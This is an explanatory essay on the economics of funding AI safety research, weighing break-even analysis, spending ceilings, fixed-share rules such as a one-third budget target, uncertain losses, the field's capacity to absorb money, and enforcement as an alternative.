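Very large spending could be justified if AI might kill a large part of the population. Klement's *Preventing the Terminator Scenario* describes a model by the Stanford economist Charles Jones that starts from the value American agencies put on preventing one death, about $10 million. At that value, cutting one person's risk of death by one percentage point is worth $100,000. Doing so for all of the roughly 340 million people in the United States would be worth $34 trillion.

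A $10 billion programme costs about $29 per American, so it would be worth its cost if it lowered each American's risk of death by three in a million. This doesn't count the benefit to people in other countries or future generations. But no study could detect such a small change in the risk of a disaster that has never happened. A critic could claim, with equally little evidence, that the programme would raise the risk by three in a million because some of the research would make AI more capable.

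*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates how much society should pay to avoid an AI catastrophe if nobody can halt AI development. It compares a future in which advanced AI might end humanity with one in which people give up part of their consumption every year and are certain to be safe. It finds that very high payments would be justified, while actual spending on safety and alignment research is close to 0% of world output. The paper calls this underinvestment "colossal". That is the right word if money can buy safety, but the comparison assumes complete safety, which no research programme offers.

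### Repaying the cost is not enough

A programme can repay its cost and still be too big, because the first few projects usually achieve more than the last. Suppose spending *C* billion dollars on research prevents a fraction 0.05 × (1 − e^(−*C*/5)) of the $853 billion in losses, so that no amount of research could prevent more than 5%. Any programme smaller than about $43 billion would then more than repay its cost. But beyond about $10.7 billion, each extra dollar would prevent less than a dollar of harm, so the best programme would be about a quarter of the size of the largest one that breaks even.

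A result from computer security gives a rough ceiling on spending. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, an organisation should spend at most about 37% of its expected loss on protection, and often far less. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this to companies' controls on AI agents. If expected losses were $100 billion a year, the ceiling would be $37 billion, far more than anyone proposes to spend on public research.

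Even that ceiling holds only if returns diminish steadily. If spending $90 would prevent an otherwise certain loss of $100, and spending any less would achieve nothing, then spending $90 would be justified. Some foundational research may be like this, because an incomplete proof of safety may protect nobody.

### Fixed shares and comparisons

Some proposals set safety funding as a share of another budget instead of estimating losses. In *Science* in 2024, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). The United States spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025, according to *Innovation Lightbulb*, published by the American think tank CSIS. A third of that is $1.1 billion a year.

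The proposal is less radical than it may sound because "safety and ethical use" is a broad category. NSF could reach a third mainly by funding more work on privacy and fairness, without adding much to research on preventing serious harm. If NSF still devotes 10% to 15% of its AI money to trustworthy AI, as its computing directorate did between 2018 and 2022, it would have to roughly double or triple that share. The Federation of American Scientists recommended a softer approach, in which NSF would consider trustworthiness in every AI grant application and give priority to making foundation models, the large models behind chatbots, safer.

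An agency could also raise safety's share of its AI research spending to a third without spending more on safety. If it spends $100 million on safety and $900 million on other AI research, it can meet the target by cutting the other research to $200 million. A promised share can also shrink if it is based on current resources and the total grows. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years. If its computing power doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 1.25% of what it had after four years.

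Funding set as a share of private AI investment would at least grow with the industry. CSIS puts that investment at more than $109 billion in the United States in 2024. One per cent of it is also about $1.1 billion, or about a third of federal non-defence spending on AI research. But investment can collapse while people keep using the models it paid for, so funding could fall while the need for safety research remained.

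| Rule, applied to the United States | Implied spending a year |
|---|---|
| One third of non-defence federal AI research, fiscal 2025 | $1.1 billion |
| One third of all federal AI research, fiscal 2025 estimate | $1.4 billion |
| 1% of private AI investment, 2024 | $1.1 billion |
| One third of private AI investment, 2024 | $36 billion |
| Carchidi's neuro-symbolic AI proposal for the New Lines Institute, averaged over five years | $0.3 billion |

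Spending $1.1 billion a year would be worthwhile if it prevented 1.1% of losses of $100 billion a year, or 11% of losses of $10 billion. Those figures don't support a third or 1% in particular. The one-third rule is better understood as a statement of priorities. It is useful as one because a legislature can easily check whether an agency has followed it, provided the agency publishes what it counts as safety.

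Comparisons with aviation, nuclear power or medicine seem more grounded, since those fields have long experience of preventing accidents, but the result depends on whether research spending is compared with investment or with losses. In an invented example, a country spends $500 million a year on aviation safety research, invests $250 billion in aviation and loses $10 billion to accidents. Its research spending is 0.2% of investment, and the same share of American AI investment would be about $220 million a year. It is also 5% of losses, which would be $5 billion if AI losses were $100 billion. Aircraft makers and drug companies also pay for much of the testing of their own products, so matching a field's total spending wouldn't show how much the public should pay.

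Spending on safety has often followed accidents. CNAS (2026), another American think tank, describes a software error in a Patriot missile battery that let an Iraqi missile through in 1991, killing 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriot systems shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Failures like these led to decades of investment in testing. A government that used such fields as a guide might therefore copy budgets set after disasters, even though its aim is to prevent one.

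### Unknown losses

Nobody knows how much harm AI will do, which is an obvious objection to all these calculations. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, Jackson (2026) cites scenarios based on past cyber incidents, industrial accidents and natural disasters, with costs ranging from millions of dollars to billions or more. Jackson expects that frequent accidents could add up to a very large total cost even if none were a national catastrophe.

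Carpenter (2026) replies in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the American government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and should do the same for the most severe AI risks. This would produce cost estimates that people could check and compare. It would help less with probabilities, since insurers can estimate the cost of a given attack on a power grid more easily than its likelihood.

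Uncertainty about the losses can also strengthen the case for spending. If there is a 90% chance that losses will be $1 billion a year and a 10% chance that they will be $1 trillion, the expected loss is about $101 billion a year. The $10 billion programme would then probably not repay its cost, but it would still be worth funding, just as fire insurance is worth buying even though most houses never burn down. This holds only if the research works in the disastrous case. A method that prevents 2% of ordinary chatbot failures but does nothing about the trillion-dollar disaster would save only about $150 million over the ten years.

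Indirect losses also belong in the estimate. RAND's Jason Matheny warned Congress in 2023 that the United States could lose its lead in AI after a major accident, much as nuclear accidents set back acceptance of nuclear power. The United States might reasonably count that loss when setting its own budget, but much of it could be another country's gain.

### Is 1.2% a low bar?

The fraction prevented is even more of a guess than the losses. Defenders of break-even analysis can reply that nobody has to estimate it exactly, only to judge whether it is above the threshold. A threshold of 1.2% sounds easy to meet, but the research has to clear several hurdles first:

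- It has a 50% chance of producing a useful method.
- Developers have a 50% chance of adopting the method.
- The method applies to 20% of all AI losses.
- It halves the losses to which it applies.
- There is a 50% chance that nobody else would have developed it anyway.

Multiplying these figures gives 1.25%, which is barely enough to justify the spending, although none of the figures is especially pessimistic for a single method. If the chance of adoption were 25%, the programme would lose money. A $10 billion programme would fund many methods, so the total could be several times higher, but some of the methods would address the same failures.

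Some models suggest much larger benefits. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled a company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research during an 18-month period of very rapid AI progress. In the main scenario, customers give up the equivalent of about two months of services at the period's average level. The extra research cuts the chance of catastrophe by about a third, from 75% to 51%, or by nearly half, from 25% to 14%, if the risk starts lower. Gan says these results describe a scenario built from judgements about risk and are not estimates of real probabilities. They also concern a company with its own leading models, so a university grant might achieve much less.

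Asking experts directly would be a modest improvement. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts about legal and policy measures in a Delphi study, which collects opinions over several rounds. A funder could ask experts about research in the same way, taking each hurdle separately. The answers would still be guesses, but a treasury could see which mattered most and pay for evidence about those.

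### How much could the field absorb?

Money does little good if there aren't enough capable people to use it. The UK's Alignment Project awarded grants averaging about $600,000. At that average, $1.1 billion would fund about 1,800 projects in a year, more than twice the number that applied to the Alignment Project and 30 times the number it funded. Funding every project it shortlisted would have cost only about $60 million.

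This comparison understates demand. The project ran only once and covered only alignment, while the one-third proposal also includes fairness, privacy and security. Larger grants would use up the money faster, especially if researchers need to train big models, as LawZero does. But a country that tried to spend $1.1 billion in the first year would probably raise the salaries of people already in the field and encourage others to relabel existing work as safety.

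A lack of interest is not the main constraint. More than 3,700 people applied to the Federation of American Scientists' policy fellowship programme, according to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. But they applied to do policy work, which doesn't add to the number of people who can supervise doctoral students in interpretability.

Public institutions can also lack the capacity to use more money well. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described US CAISI as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research. If Congress grants the larger budget the president has requested, the centre could spend the extra money on computing and contractors, but it would still need someone to direct the work, and outside researchers can't build on results it doesn't publish.

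The usual answer to the shortage of researchers is to increase funding gradually. A budget that starts at $200 million and grows by 40% a year reaches almost $1.1 billion after five years, about the time it takes to train a doctoral student. AI might also relieve the shortage. The Institute for Progress (IFP) reports that over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 stating that these companies were close to fully automating AI research. If they are right, more of the money could go to computing, though people would still have to judge results that can't be evaluated by a score alone. A five-year build-up would also look slow. A sensible compromise would be to expand training and computing immediately, and to raise research grants each year only if reviewers are still turning down good proposals.

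### Better uses for the money

Break-even analysis compares a programme only with doing nothing, so it can't show whether the same money would do more good in enforcement or public health. A stricter test compares the programme's return with that of the best alternative. If a vaccination campaign prevents $5 of harm for every $1 it costs, the $10 billion research programme would have to prevent nearly 6% of AI losses to match it, rather than the 1.2% needed to break even.

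Although public health has decades of evidence about what works, a government needn't put all its money into whichever programme has the highest average return. Once a vaccination campaign has reached the people who are easiest to reach, the next dollar does less good, while a young research field may still have cheap, useful projects that nobody has funded. This argument is much stronger for the first few hundred million dollars of AI safety research funding than for the tenth billion.

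Enforcement is a stronger alternative to research. Existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, according to Casper and colleagues, so making companies use them might prevent more harm next year than inventing new ones. Jackson would also spend on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from AI accidents, partly because some accidents happen in complicated systems however good the safeguards are. Nobody has shown that these alternatives would do better, and Romanosky and colleagues consider the effectiveness of legal and policy measures uncertain too.

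A government should fund enforcement before research when existing methods can prevent a harm, because a good method does little if developers are free to ignore it. Research has the stronger case for funding when inspectors would have no reliable method to enforce.
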